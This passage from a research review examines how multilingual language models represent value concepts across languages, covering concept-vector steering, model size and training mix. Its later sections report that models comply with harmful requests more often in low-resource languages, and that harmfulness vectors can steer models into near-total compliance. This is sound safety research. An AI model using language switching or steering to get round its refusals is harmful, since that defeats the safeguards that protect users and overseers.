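Scherbakov and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of concept vectors. They tested recognition in held-out languages and also used the vectors to steer Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

For 1,035 of the researchers' 1,036 pairs of opposites, another language model wrote 24 neutral prompts per pair, on subjects where a response could express either side. One prompt asks for a social media post about whether people can change their economic circumstances. Without steering, Llama-3.1 answered hopefully. When the researchers added the vector from hardiness towards helplessness, it wrote that people born into poverty rarely rise above it. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: expressing the concept, staying on the subject and fluency. The combined scores averaged 1.18 to 1.27 at each model's best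 setting.

When the researchers steered towards the second concept in a pair at the highest strength, 47% of Qwen's responses were repetitive, compared with 2% of Gemma's. The vectors combine stories in all five languages, so their success shows that an average over languages has an effect, but not that each language would produce the same vector. A stricter test would take a vector from one language and use it to steer responses in another, as *Same Values, Different Languages?* did with its Chinese vectors.

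Scherbakov and colleagues also varied the format in which the model read a story, for example as something the user had written or as the model's own answer. Vectors for moral and emotional contrasts, such as comforting against tormenting, hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Vectors for style and reasoning habits changed more, and the one for wordiness against brevity scored 0.89 to 0.93. Translations often change how formal or wordy a text is, and moral vectors seem fairly insensitive to such changes, which is reassuring for comparisons between languages.

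However, the vectors for honor, shame and face, like those for loyalty and truthfulness, need many stories to stabilize. All six pairs about them were in the slowest third in every model tested. One might also expect these concepts to vary between cultures, so a study with few examples could easily mistake noise for a cultural difference.

### Where the methods agree

These studies support the results from mean-difference vectors on several points. Moral content is readable in every language the researchers tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, it is clearest around the middle of the 32 layers. Scherbakov and colleagues found the best separation in layer 14, and Hu, Zeng and colleagues found it in layer 17. Yu and colleagues found the sparse features that best match the foundations in layers 15 to 19. This pattern may not hold for all models, though. Of the two Qwen models that Yu and colleagues analyzed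 this way, one had the best match near the first and last layers, and the other only near the last.

The studies disagree most clearly about how similar the representations are across languages. Xu and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.95 between English and French vectors, and Scherbakov and colleagues found about the same when they left out one of their five languages, which include Mandarin. In *The Straight and Narrow*, only one class in ten transferred well between English and Chinese in both directions. These results may differ partly because cosine similarity and probe accuracy measure different things.

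The source of the examples probably matters more. Xu and colleagues translated the same English pairs into every language, and Scherbakov and colleagues generated all their stories from one description of each concept. Hu, Zeng and colleagues defined the foundations using a separate dictionary for each language, and found much less agreement. So models seem to represent a given moral contrast similarly in large languages, but speakers of those languages may use the same name for different contrasts. Computing the cosine between English and Chinese vectors from the two dictionaries would make the comparison more direct.

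The range of languages is narrow:

| Study | Languages | What it compares between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hämmerl and colleagues | Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, German | Moral scores for the same actions |
| *The Straight and Narrow* | Chinese, English | Transfer of probes |
| *Following the Whispers of Values* | Chinese, English | Overlap between values, counted within each language |
| Yu and colleagues | English | Nothing |
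| Scherbakov and colleagues | Chinese, English, German, Russian, Spanish | Recognition and direction of vectors |

The work on moral foundations and value neurons covers only English and Chinese, two of the languages with the most text online. All five studies together cover seven languages. Czech is probably the closest to low-resource, although Hämmerl and colleagues class it as relatively high-resource. None of these methods has been used to check the results for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili or Chichewa, which still depend on translated pairs and on models from 2022 and 2023.

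## The effect of model size

Xu and colleagues tested three sizes of each model family, nine models in all. Larger models are often said to be more consistent across languages, which can mean that they recognize value concepts better in each language, that their vectors for the same concept are more similar across languages, or that a vector from one language works better in another. In these models, recognition improved with size, similarity did not rise steadily, and transfer mostly improved.

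The table gives recognition accuracy for two of the seven concepts, as a percentage averaged over all 16 languages, along with a transfer score from 0 to 100.

| Model | Parameters | Deontology | Fairness | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 560 million | 75.4 | 64.7 | 48 |
| BLOOMZ | 1.7 billion | 79.4 | 66.8 | 58 |
| BLOOMZ | 7.1 billion | 82.1 | 70.0 | 71 |
| Qwen-chat | 1.8 billion | 75.3 | 63.9 | 37 |
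| Qwen-chat | 7 billion | 81.0 | 69.4 | 42 |
| Qwen-chat | 14 billion | 86.6 | 73.9 | 46 |
| Llama-2-chat | 7 billion | 82.3 | 66.3 | 30 |
| Llama-2-chat | 13 billion | 83.6 | 68.6 | 47 |
| Llama-2-chat | 70 billion | 85.2 | 70.3 | 47 |

### Which languages gain from size

Average accuracy rose at every step in size, in all three families, for every concept except harmfulness, which had little room to improve. The gains varied a lot. Accuracy on deontology rose 11.3 points in Qwen-chat over an eightfold increase in size, but only 2.9 points in Llama-2-chat over a tenfold increase. The larger size of the smallest Llama-2-chat model can't fully explain this difference, because Qwen-chat gained 5.6 points between 7 and 14 billion parameters alone.

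For most concepts, size helped more in languages the model had learned. Between the smallest and largest Llama-2-chat models, deontology accuracy rose from 88.2% to 91.6% in the 12 languages on the training list, and from 64.5% to 66.1% in the four missing from it. Up to about one percentage point of that second gain could be luck, because the largest model has more layers to pick the best from.

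The same pattern is clearer in BLOOMZ, whose list of training languages includes neither Finnish nor Japanese. Across the three model sizes, from smallest to largest, accuracy on commonsense morality barely changed in Finnish (56.5%, 56.7% and 56.5%) but rose in Japanese (65.5%, 72.2% and 78.7%). The larger models seem to make better use of the characters that Japanese shares with Chinese.

Increasing model size doesn't reliably narrow the gap between large and small languages. From the smallest BLOOMZ model to the largest, English's lead over Chichewa shrank from 20 points to 9 for toxicity and from 12.2 to 9.4 for truthfulness, but it grew from 15.9 to 18.1 for deontology and from 19.1 to 22.6 for commonsense morality. The English score for toxicity was already above 90% in the smallest model and didn't improve, so any improvement in Chichewa narrowed the gap.

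### Similarity needs a baseline at every size

Xu and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between different languages' concept vectors, averaged at each layer, doesn't rise steadily with model size. Recognition could still improve with size, because a Spanish vector can get better at ordering Spanish texts without getting any closer to the French one.

The cosine between some languages, such as English and French, also had little room to rise, because their vectors were already very similar in the models with about 7 billion parameters. The paper gives the baseline cosine between different concepts only for models of that size. If the vectors for fairness and truthfulness are further apart in larger models, an unchanged cosine between English and French fairness would be a closer match relative to that baseline.

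*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) shows how much a baseline can change. Serbian speakers write in both Latin and Cyrillic scripts, and the two versions of a sentence share no tokens. Karne ran 30 sentences in both scripts through five sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and used sparse autoencoders to identify the features active at the end of each sentence. The overlap is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one.

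| Sentences compared across the two scripts | 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Sentence and a paraphrase | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, a sentence overlapped with its own copy in the other script only slightly more than with an unrelated sentence. In the largest, the overlap was three times as high. The paraphrases are probably the better guide to translation, because their wording changes too. Their overlap stayed flat, but their lead over unrelated sentences more than tripled, from 0.07 to 0.26. Karne suggests, though nobody has tested this, that the overlap stayed flat because larger models get better at matching content across scripts but also more sensitive to exact wording, and the two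 effects cancel out.

The same could be true of value vectors, but these results can't show it. They come from two scripts of one language, and the sentences weren't chosen to test moral concepts.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar result between separate languages. The company's Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The researchers compared paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations, and the increase was especially large between languages with different writing systems. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either model, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The texts covered a wide range of topics, so the result concerns shared meaning in general rather than moral concepts in particular, and it covers only three languages, all with plenty of text.

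*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares, across 16 languages, the parts of a model that make verbs agree with their subjects. It finds no single relationship between the number of parameters and how similar these parts are across languages. Better performance in a language didn't guarantee more similarity either. The study covers grammar rather than values, but given its results, it seems too simple to say as a general rule that larger models represent different languages more similarly.

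### What the transfer score counts

The transfer score is the percentage of transfers in which a vector from another language did at least as well as the target language's own. It covers the 56 possible transfers among the eight languages that Llama-2 and BLOOMZ share. As model size increased, the number of successful transfers rose from 27 to 33 to 40 for BLOOMZ and from 21 to 24 to 26 for Qwen-chat. For Llama-2-chat, it rose from 17 to 27 and then stayed at 27.

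The rise in BLOOMZ is fairly convincing, but an increase of two or three successes in Qwen-chat is not, because results for single languages vary erratically with model size. In the smallest Qwen-chat, all seven borrowed vectors succeeded on Vietnamese pairs, but only three did in the middle model and six in the largest. The two larger Llama-2-chat models have the same total, but successes on Chinese pairs rose from one to five and those on French pairs fell from four to one.

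It is also unclear what a perfect score would be. If a model had exactly the same fairness direction in every language, a borrowed vector and the local one would differ only by noise, and the borrowed one would do at least as well a little more than half the time. A score near 50 could therefore come from almost complete sharing, or from a mixture of transfers that work well and others that fail badly. The average loss in accuracy from using a borrowed vector would be easier to compare between model sizes.

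### Larger models and harmful requests

Despite better recognition, the larger models' refusals were less consistent across languages. Across the 11 non-English languages on Llama-2's list, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat complied with 6.4% of harmful requests, the 13-billion version with 8.4% and the 70-billion version with 9.9%. In English, none of the three complied with more than one of the 103 requests. Xu and colleagues were surprised by the increase and suggest that larger models are better at following instructions in general, including harmful ones.

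The figures for single languages fit that suggestion. Between the smallest and largest models, compliance rose in the five of the 11 languages with the smallest shares of Llama-2's training data (Korean, Catalan, Indonesian, Finnish and Hungarian) and fell or stayed the same in the other six. A small model with weak Finnish may give a stock refusal or garbled text where a larger one can write an answer, and safety training that was mostly in English may not carry over to the larger model's Finnish answers.

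About half of the total rise comes from Catalan, where compliance went from 8.7% to 27.2%. The scoring may have contributed. The researchers machine-translated the replies into English and counted a reply as compliance if it looked like normal text and didn't begin with a phrase on their list of refusals. If the larger models worded their Catalan refusals differently, some of those refusals would count as compliance.

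In a steering test from the same experiment, the researchers used harmfulness vectors to push the models towards compliance. With each language's own vector, the average compliance rate was 97% in the smallest model, 98% in the middle one and 83% in the largest. With the English vector, it was 94%, 95% and 79%. The largest model was harder to steer, perhaps because the range of strengths tried suited it less well. But the English vector was only three or four percentage points behind the local ones at every size, so this test provides no evidence that size changes how well the English vector works in other languages.

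Studies of factual knowledge have found a similar split between ability and consistency. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025), larger models such as Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 32B answered more questions correctly, but their answers were less consistent across languages. They still could not access in Yoruba what they had learned in other languages. Consistency can fall whenever a model improves faster in one language than in another. If a small model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly in English and 30 in Yoruba, its answers must differ on at least 10. If a larger model answers 90 and 50 correctly, its answers must differ on at least 40.

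*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) also finds that increasing model size does little to improve consistency across languages, and suggests that similar internal representations may be necessary but not sufficient for consistent answers. For moral judgments, *One Model, Many Morals* reports that larger models don't systematically have smaller gaps between languages.

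### Separating size from training

Comparing models from different families can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training text, vocabulary and later training. The smallest BLOOMZ ordered 78.6% of the Tamil deontology pairs correctly, while the largest Llama-2-chat, with 125 times as many parameters, ordered 65.6% correctly. Training text could explain this gap, since only BLOOMZ is known to have been trained on Tamil.

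For the same reason, two newer studies can't show whether size matters. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) and the main experiments in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) both use one model from each of the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1 families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Comparing models within a family is better, but the larger models may also have been trained on more text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) used CKA on translated sentences to compare models from one family, each trained on a single language. Models for different languages became more similar as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes have 39 million parameters, and those trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes have 125 million.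 Similarity also rose with more text within each model size, so more text can raise it without a larger model.

These models share no parameters, but at 1,000 megabytes their average similarity on one set of sentences, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the translations. Languages can therefore look more alike inside larger models partly because the models learn each language better. CKA ignores rotations, so languages can score as similar without sharing a direction for any concept.

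A limited search in October 2026 found no study that measures value concepts across languages at several sizes of one recent model family. Yu and colleagues studied models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but only in English. The five sizes of Gemma 3 would be well suited to repeating the original experiment, with a different-concept baseline for each size.

None of the studies found looks for value concepts inside a frontier model of 2026. Outside researchers can't do this for closed models, because the developers don't release the hidden states. *One Model, Many Morals* includes open models from 2026, in the Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4 families, but it tests their answers, not their internal states. Among these studies, the largest model tested for value concepts in all 16 languages is the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, from 2023.

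## The effect of the training language mix

Xu and colleagues chose their three model families partly because the language mix of their training text differs widely. English makes up 89.7% of the training text for Llama-2 and 30.0% for BLOOMZ. Qwen's developers don't publish shares, but English and Chinese account for much of its text. If the mix shapes how a model represents values, the three families should differ in which languages share a representation of a concept.

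### Three models of about the same size

In Llama-2-chat-7B, the concept vectors for English differ somewhat from those for the other languages, as do the vectors for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa in BLOOMZ-7B1. Qwen-chat-7B's vectors don't group clearly around its two main languages. Xu and colleagues conclude that vectors are more likely to differ between a high-resource and a low-resource language.

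This rule fits Llama-2 well. English has about 560 times as much text as French, the next largest of the languages studied, while the other 11 differ from each other by a factor of about five. The rule fits BLOOMZ less well. Catalan, at 1.10% of the text, belongs with the large languages, and Tamil, at 0.49%, belongs with the scarce ones, although Tamil has 7,000 times as much text as Chichewa. Catalan may benefit from its close relatives French, Spanish and Portuguese, which together supply 29% of the text. Tamil's only relative in the study is Telugu, which has even less text. But Indonesian, at 1.24%, also belongs with the large languages and has no relatives among the 12 BLOOMZ languages studied, so relatives can't be the whole explanation.

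English is only partly separate from other languages in Llama-2. The average cosine between English and French vectors is 0.95 in both Llama-2-chat-7B and BLOOMZ-7B1, although English makes up 90% of the training text for Llama-2 and 30% for BLOOMZ. French is among the languages closest to English in Llama-2, so the gap must be wider for others.

The models also differ in the direction of transfer. For each of eight languages, the table shows how many of the seven borrowed vectors did at least as well as the language's own.

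| Target language | Share of Llama-2 text | Successes, Llama-2-chat-7B | Successes, Qwen-chat-7B | Share of BLOOMZ text | Successes, BLOOMZ-7B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 0 | 1 | 30.04% | 7 |
| French | 0.16% | 2 | 4 | 12.90% | 7 |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 1 | 1 | 16.17% | 1 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 2 | 0 | 10.85% | 5 |
| Portuguese | 0.09% | 1 | 5 | 4.91% | 4 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 1 | 3 | 2.71% | 7 |
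| Catalan | 0.04% | 4 | 5 | 1.10% | 3 |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 6 | 5 | 1.24% | 6 |

In Llama-2, vectors taken from another language work best in the languages with the least training text. The pattern is weaker in Qwen, where English and Chinese vectors are hard to match with vectors from other languages, but Spanish vectors are even harder. Xu and colleagues describe transfer in BLOOMZ as fairly balanced in both directions, except that transfer into the languages with the least training text still works better than transfer out of them.

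The training mix can't explain all of this. Exactly one borrowed vector succeeds on Chinese pairs in each of the three models, though Chinese makes up 0.13% of one training set and 16.17% of another. The smallest and largest BLOOMZ models have the same training mix, but only one borrowed vector succeeds on English pairs in the smallest, compared with seven in the largest.

Part of the contrast may come from the transfer test, which favors vectors taken from another language when a language's own vector is weak. On deontology, English leads every other language by at least 5.5 points in Llama-2-chat-7B but has no lead in BLOOMZ-7B1.

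### The Spanish exception

Spanish vectors in BLOOMZ-7B1 differ from those of other languages, and Xu and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Neither of their main explanations fits, because Spanish is the fourth-largest language in the table and three of its close relatives are also in the training text.

Toxicity may explain why Spanish differs from the other languages. BLOOMZ-7B1 does as well in Spanish as in English on deontology and truthfulness, but it orders only 87.1% of the Spanish toxicity pairs correctly, about four points below Portuguese and slightly below Tamil and Telugu. The two smaller BLOOMZ models also score lower on toxicity in Spanish than in Portuguese. Poor translation is probably not the cause, because Llama-2-chat-7B orders 96.8% of the same Spanish pairs correctly. Xu and colleagues average the similarity over all seven concepts, so a large mismatch on one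 concept could lower the average for Spanish. Separate similarity figures for each concept would show whether toxicity is responsible.

Whatever the cause, the mismatch in direction doesn't stop five of the seven borrowed vectors from succeeding on Spanish pairs.

### Why three models can't settle the cause

Xu and colleagues advise developers not to let one language dominate the training data, as English does in Llama-2, and to balance the other languages better, especially those with the least data. They expect this to make concepts more consistent across languages and models less vulnerable to harmful requests in other languages. They warn that differences in the models' proficiency in each language, or unobserved factors, may have biased the findings behind this advice.

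The caution is justified because, as with model size, a comparison between families can't isolate one cause. The families also differ in architecture, vocabulary and amount of training text.

The difference in later training complicates the comparison between Llama-2-chat and BLOOMZ the most. Llama-2-chat had safety training, mostly in English, while BLOOMZ was trained to carry out a range of tasks. Safety training could shift the vectors for harmfulness and toxicity more in English than in other languages, which would set English apart even if the pretraining text were perfectly balanced. Yu and colleagues found that later training changes how easily a model's moral foundations can be told apart in English. Repeating the comparison on the base version of Llama-2, which has only had pretraining, would show how much of the separation came from pretraining.

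To isolate the effect of the language mix, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different text, or follow one model as its training text changes. Several teams have done this, but they studied general concepts, whole sentences or test scores, not the seven value concepts.

### Changing the share of English

Harrasse and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the contrast between Llama-2 and BLOOMZ. Their small models developed shared features in the middle layers even when 90% of the training text was English, so a dominant language doesn't by itself prevent sharing. But each of the other four languages still made up 2.5% of the text, about 15 times the French share in Llama-2, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a language has almost no training text.

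The advice to avoid dominance also combines two possible problems, too much English and too little text in other languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates them. In one experiment, the researchers kept the total amount of text fixed, so more English meant less of the other languages. In another, they kept non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English, up to a total of 225 billion. They concluded that more English does not harm the other languages as long as those have enough text. English reached 60% of the total in that experiment, well below its share in Llama-2. The result suggests that developers should add text in small languages and may not need to remove any English.

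An equal split doesn't seem to be ideal either. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) compares small models trained on three languages in different proportions. With equal thirds, the average score across languages was 46.23. The best mixture, which gave one language 60% and the others 20% each, scored 46.67, a lead small enough to be chance. Both papers measure test performance, which can stay the same while a model's concept vectors change.

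### When shared concepts appear

Körner and colleagues used their 26 snapshots of EuroLLM to test whether a model learns separate concepts for each language before merging them. They compared two kinds of swapped-in hidden state, one averaged over translations between languages other than English and one taken from prompts in which the model copied an English word. If the model had learned English concepts before shared ones, the English states should have worked much better than the averaged ones in early snapshots.

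At first, English states worked best when the model had to answer in English, but the multilingual average worked nearly as well. For answers in Chinese or Russian, the multilingual average did as well or better throughout training. The model therefore doesn't seem to form separate concepts for each language much earlier than shared ones. A brief early stage of separate concepts could have fallen between snapshots, since 26 snapshots over four trillion tokens would be about 150 billion tokens apart if evenly spaced.

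The model handled common concepts better than rare ones. When the answer was in English, it expressed most of the frequent swapped-in words correctly from early in training but almost never expressed some of the rarer ones correctly. The test used 398 concepts, all nouns. If the same holds for moral vocabulary, a model could share an everyday idea such as lying across languages but not a rarer one, even with plenty of text in both languages.

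EuroLLM's developers also changed the training text near the end, which gives some evidence about which data help:

| | First 90% of training | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3.6 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
| English share | 50% | 32.5% |
| General web text | 77% | 46.6% |
| High-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia | 9% | 34.4% |
| Translated text | Mostly paired with English | Paired across many languages |

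Word translation improved in the last phase, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues credit the new translated text, which pairs these languages directly with each other. But the share of high-quality text almost quadrupled at the same time, and the English share fell by a third. Any of these changes could have helped the smaller languages, and the snapshots can't show which did.

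### Whether translated text is needed

*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* tests translated text more directly. The researchers trained four models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of 80% English and 20% Finnish text. Parallel text, in which a sentence appears next to its translation, made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training data, depending on the model.

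The researchers compared the languages using a relative of CKA, which measures how closely patterns match in the hidden states of translated sentences. The score peaked at about 0.7 in all four models. They also counted neurons whose activity indicates the language of a text, and steered the models to continue English stories in Finnish. Another model graded the continuations from 1 to 4 for how well they followed the story.

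| Parallel text in training | None | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons specific to Finnish | 496 | 423 | 398 | 437 |
| Neurons specific to English | 317 | 274 | 243 | 279 |
| Neurons largely indifferent to language | 50,716 | 50,719 | 51,051 | 50,696 |
| Coherence of steered Finnish stories | 2.32 | 2.23 | 2.34 | 2.46 |

The model trained without parallel text has somewhat more language-specific neurons than the models trained with it, but the 5% model has more than the 2% model, so the effect doesn't grow steadily with the amount of parallel text. The 5% model wrote the most coherent steered stories, but it also wrote the most coherent Finnish without steering. Parallel text seemed to help models stay coherent under steering earlier in training. During roughly the first fifth of training, steering reduced coherence least in the 5% model and most in the model without parallel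 text, but this difference later faded.

To keep the subject matter similar, the researchers drew 5% of every model's training text from the same collection of translations. The model without parallel text was therefore apparently trained on many of the same sentences, but not next to their translations. The results show that pairing sentences with their translations adds little, but they don't show that a model can do without similar content in both languages.

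Rotation does not affect the main similarity measure, just as it does not affect CKA, and neither does stretching. Training on parallel text could therefore bring the English and Finnish vectors for fairness closer together without raising the score. Cosine similarity would rise, but the researchers found their cosines hard to interpret because even an untrained model gave translations a higher cosine than random sentence pairs. Names and numbers that look the same in both languages may explain that result.

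These results seem to conflict with the view of Körner and colleagues that a small amount of text translated between many languages improves the fit between them. A third experiment helps explain the difference. For *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), researchers removed every document containing more than one language, which was less than 2% of the data, and trained models from scratch on the rest. These models were much worse at translation than models trained on all the data, but about as good at most other multilingual tasks. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on mixed-language text, reports that their BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, was 56% lower. Most of the loss came from removing parallel text, which pairs passages with their translations, and much less came from removing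 text that switches languages midway.

To translate, a model must represent a meaning and then find the right word for it in another language. Parallel text seems to help mainly with the second step. Körner and colleagues measured success by whether the model produced the right word, so they would see an improvement even if the concepts hadn't changed. The English–Finnish experiment, which mostly measured hidden states, found little change. In its last phase, EuroLLM more often produced the exact word the researchers expected, while the share of acceptable synonyms stayed the same. Körner and colleagues take this as a sign of more precise concepts, but better word choice would produce the same result.

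The two studies also changed different things. EuroLLM trained on parallel text throughout, and its developers changed which languages were paired. The English–Finnish experiment had only one possible pair, and it changed the amount of parallel text. To test Körner and colleagues' suggestion directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on equal amounts of parallel text, one with text paired only with English and the other with text paired across many languages.

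### Languages that never shared a model

Zhou and colleagues went further than removing parallel text by training a separate model on each language. The models still grew more similar as they learned from more text. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the text for the other languages in their main comparison, so stray English can't explain much of that similarity.

The researchers then tested whether they could convert one model's hidden states into another's by rotation. They fitted each rotation on translated sentences and applied it to new ones. After rotation, the closest state in the other model was that of the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. Maps that could also stretch the space did somewhat worse.

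Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model could use another's hidden states by inserting rotated states from the English model into the German one. For example, the German model might be completing a sentence about the capital of France while the inserted state represented another country. The other country's capital became more likely as the next word in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for states from the German model itself and about 50% for random states. For five target languages, including Chinese and Japanese, the rate ranged from 66% to 85%. They call this flipping the model's prediction, but the measure counts any increase in probability, even if the original answer remains the most likely.

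Much of the similarity between languages therefore seems to come from the text, since people write about the same world in every language. Joint training also gives the languages' representations a common orientation. A fairness vector from a model trained only on English would probably not work in one trained only on German until it was rotated, whereas in a multilingual model it might work in both languages immediately. This could help explain why measures that ignore rotation change so little with the training mix, though nobody has tested it on value vectors.

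Zhou and colleagues compared English with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic, using models that had each been trained on about a gigabyte of text. Swahili text is normally scarce, but this gave it roughly as much as English. For the four languages, CKA was 0.39 to 0.58 higher for correctly matched translations than for shuffled ones, compared with 0.62 for French and 0.59 for Chinese. Most of Swahili's disadvantage in ordinary multilingual models may therefore come from a lack of text rather than from the language itself. The researchers didn't repeat the rotation and insertion tests for these four languages.

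### How a second language changes English concepts

The experiments so far examined how other languages come to resemble English. *Double Trouble* instead examines how English concepts shift when a model also learns another language. The researchers trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

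The researchers first aligned each pair of models by rotation, using 3,000 common English words. They then placed 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as individualism and collectivism, sacred and secular, or red and white. For example, "wedding dress" might lie nearer to red in a model also trained on Chinese. Because models differ by chance, the researchers subtracted the average difference between English-only models that started from different random settings. A remaining difference above zero is larger than chance would normally produce.

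| What the two models had in common | Median extra difference, same English documents | Median extra difference, different English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The top row is the better test of the effect of adding a second language, because the English-only model in the bottom row was trained on twice as much English as the bilingual one. That probably accounts for some of the larger difference in the bottom row. The shifts were largest in the middle layers, where value concepts are usually easiest to read. They were already present at the first snapshot, a sixth of the way through the longer training runs.

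The importance of the shifts is less clear. A concept's nearest neighbors and its cosine similarities to other concepts changed much less. Averaged over 16 comparisons, these changes exceeded the chance level by only 0.015 for neighbors and 0.042 for similarities, and the excess varied by about as much between comparisons. Each bilingual combination was also trained only once, so the results are not reliable evidence that Chinese and French move a concept in different directions. The researchers also did not test whether the models' writing differed.

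Studies of value concepts often use English as the standard for other languages, but an English vector from a multilingual model may reflect more than English text. The English fairness vector in BLOOMZ, for example, could be influenced by French or Chinese text. Ten of the 50 contrasts concern values and norms, so reporting the results for those separately would be a useful first check.

### The language of safety training

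Developers also choose the language of the training that comes after pretraining, and at least for toxicity, training in English alone can change how a model behaves in other languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) tests direct preference optimization, a method that uses pairs of texts, one toxic and one not, to train a model to favor the harmless one. After training on English pairs only, the multilingual model mGPT was less likely to continue a text in a toxic way in 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Indonesian.

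The improvement was strongly correlated with how well a model could match sentences with their translations by comparing hidden states. Unlike CKA, this matching depends on the hidden states having a common orientation across languages. One plausible explanation for the correlation is that toxic Korean text occupies much the same directions in the model as toxic English text, so training that suppresses those directions in English also suppresses them in Korean. But models would probably do better at both matching and detoxification in languages with more training text, so the correlation doesn't prove that the shared representation causes the transfer.

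The researchers contrast their toxicity result with earlier studies, in which training models to refuse malicious instructions carried over to other languages much less well. A model may be able to avoid toxic text just by making certain words and tones less likely, but to refuse a request, it has to recognize that the request is harmful and then give a different kind of answer. Either step could fail in a language it knows poorly. The toxicity result therefore doesn't show that English training covers every kind of safety.

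English isn't always the best language to train on. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) covers seven languages, including Amharic and Hindi. For BLOOM-7B1, the base model for BLOOMZ-7B1, training in Spanish reduced toxicity more than training in English or German, and Hindi benefited least. In BLOOMZ, the Spanish value vectors don't match those of the other languages. If the Spanish toxicity vector is also unusual in BLOOM, then its different direction didn't prevent detoxification from spreading to other languages. Detoxification also reduced general knowledge in one model and made another worse at predicting ordinary text.

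English safety training may carry over less well to low-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares direct translations of harmful prompts with versions adapted to the local culture. The models represented the two versions very similarly, but both representations were only weakly connected to the patterns the models had learned for harm in English. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational, so it doesn't show that the weak connection makes a model answer harmful requests.

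Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, transferred English safety training to such languages without repeating it. They took models specialized in low-resource languages and replaced some of their layers with layers from a model with English safety training, or blended the two. The combined models gave less harmful answers on a multilingual safety test and did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. This probably works only because the models started from the same base, so their representations have the same orientation. The representations of the single-language models that Zhou and colleagues studied would first need to be rotated to match.

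A successful swap shows that layers with English safety training can affect answers in another language, but not that the model represents harm the same way in both. To test whether it does, researchers could give copies of one base model the same safety training in different languages and compare the harmfulness vectors before and after. The comparison would also show whether English differs from other languages in Llama-2-chat because of the pretraining text or the later safety training.

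## Harmfulness and refusal in low-resource languages

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer that it refuses in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, but the two problems have different remedies. In the first case the model has to learn more about harmful requests in Khmer, while in the second it only needs a better link between what it detects and what it writes, which could be much easier to supply.

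### How refusal varies by language

*All Languages Matter* reported this gap in 2023. It tested four widely used models of the time, including ChatGPT and Llama-2-chat, and found all of them much less safe in other languages than in English. The results were worst in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese.

Newer models still behave inconsistently across languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested ten leading models in 12 Indic languages, with 6,000 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health. Agreement between languages on whether a response was safe was only 12.8%. If that figure is the share of prompts with the same verdict in all 12 languages, it can exaggerate the inconsistency. Full agreement would be about that low even if each language departed from the usual verdict on only 16% of prompts, independently of the others.

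*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Aziz, Hanif and Koto, gives the most detailed refusal rates. It groups 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, into high-resource (more than 1%), medium-resource (0.1% to 1%) and low-resource (less than 0.1%). The low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

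| Model | 10 high-resource languages | 7 medium-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages | Lowest single language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 4.4 (Amharic) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 54.9 (Burmese) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 9.8 (Amharic) |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | |

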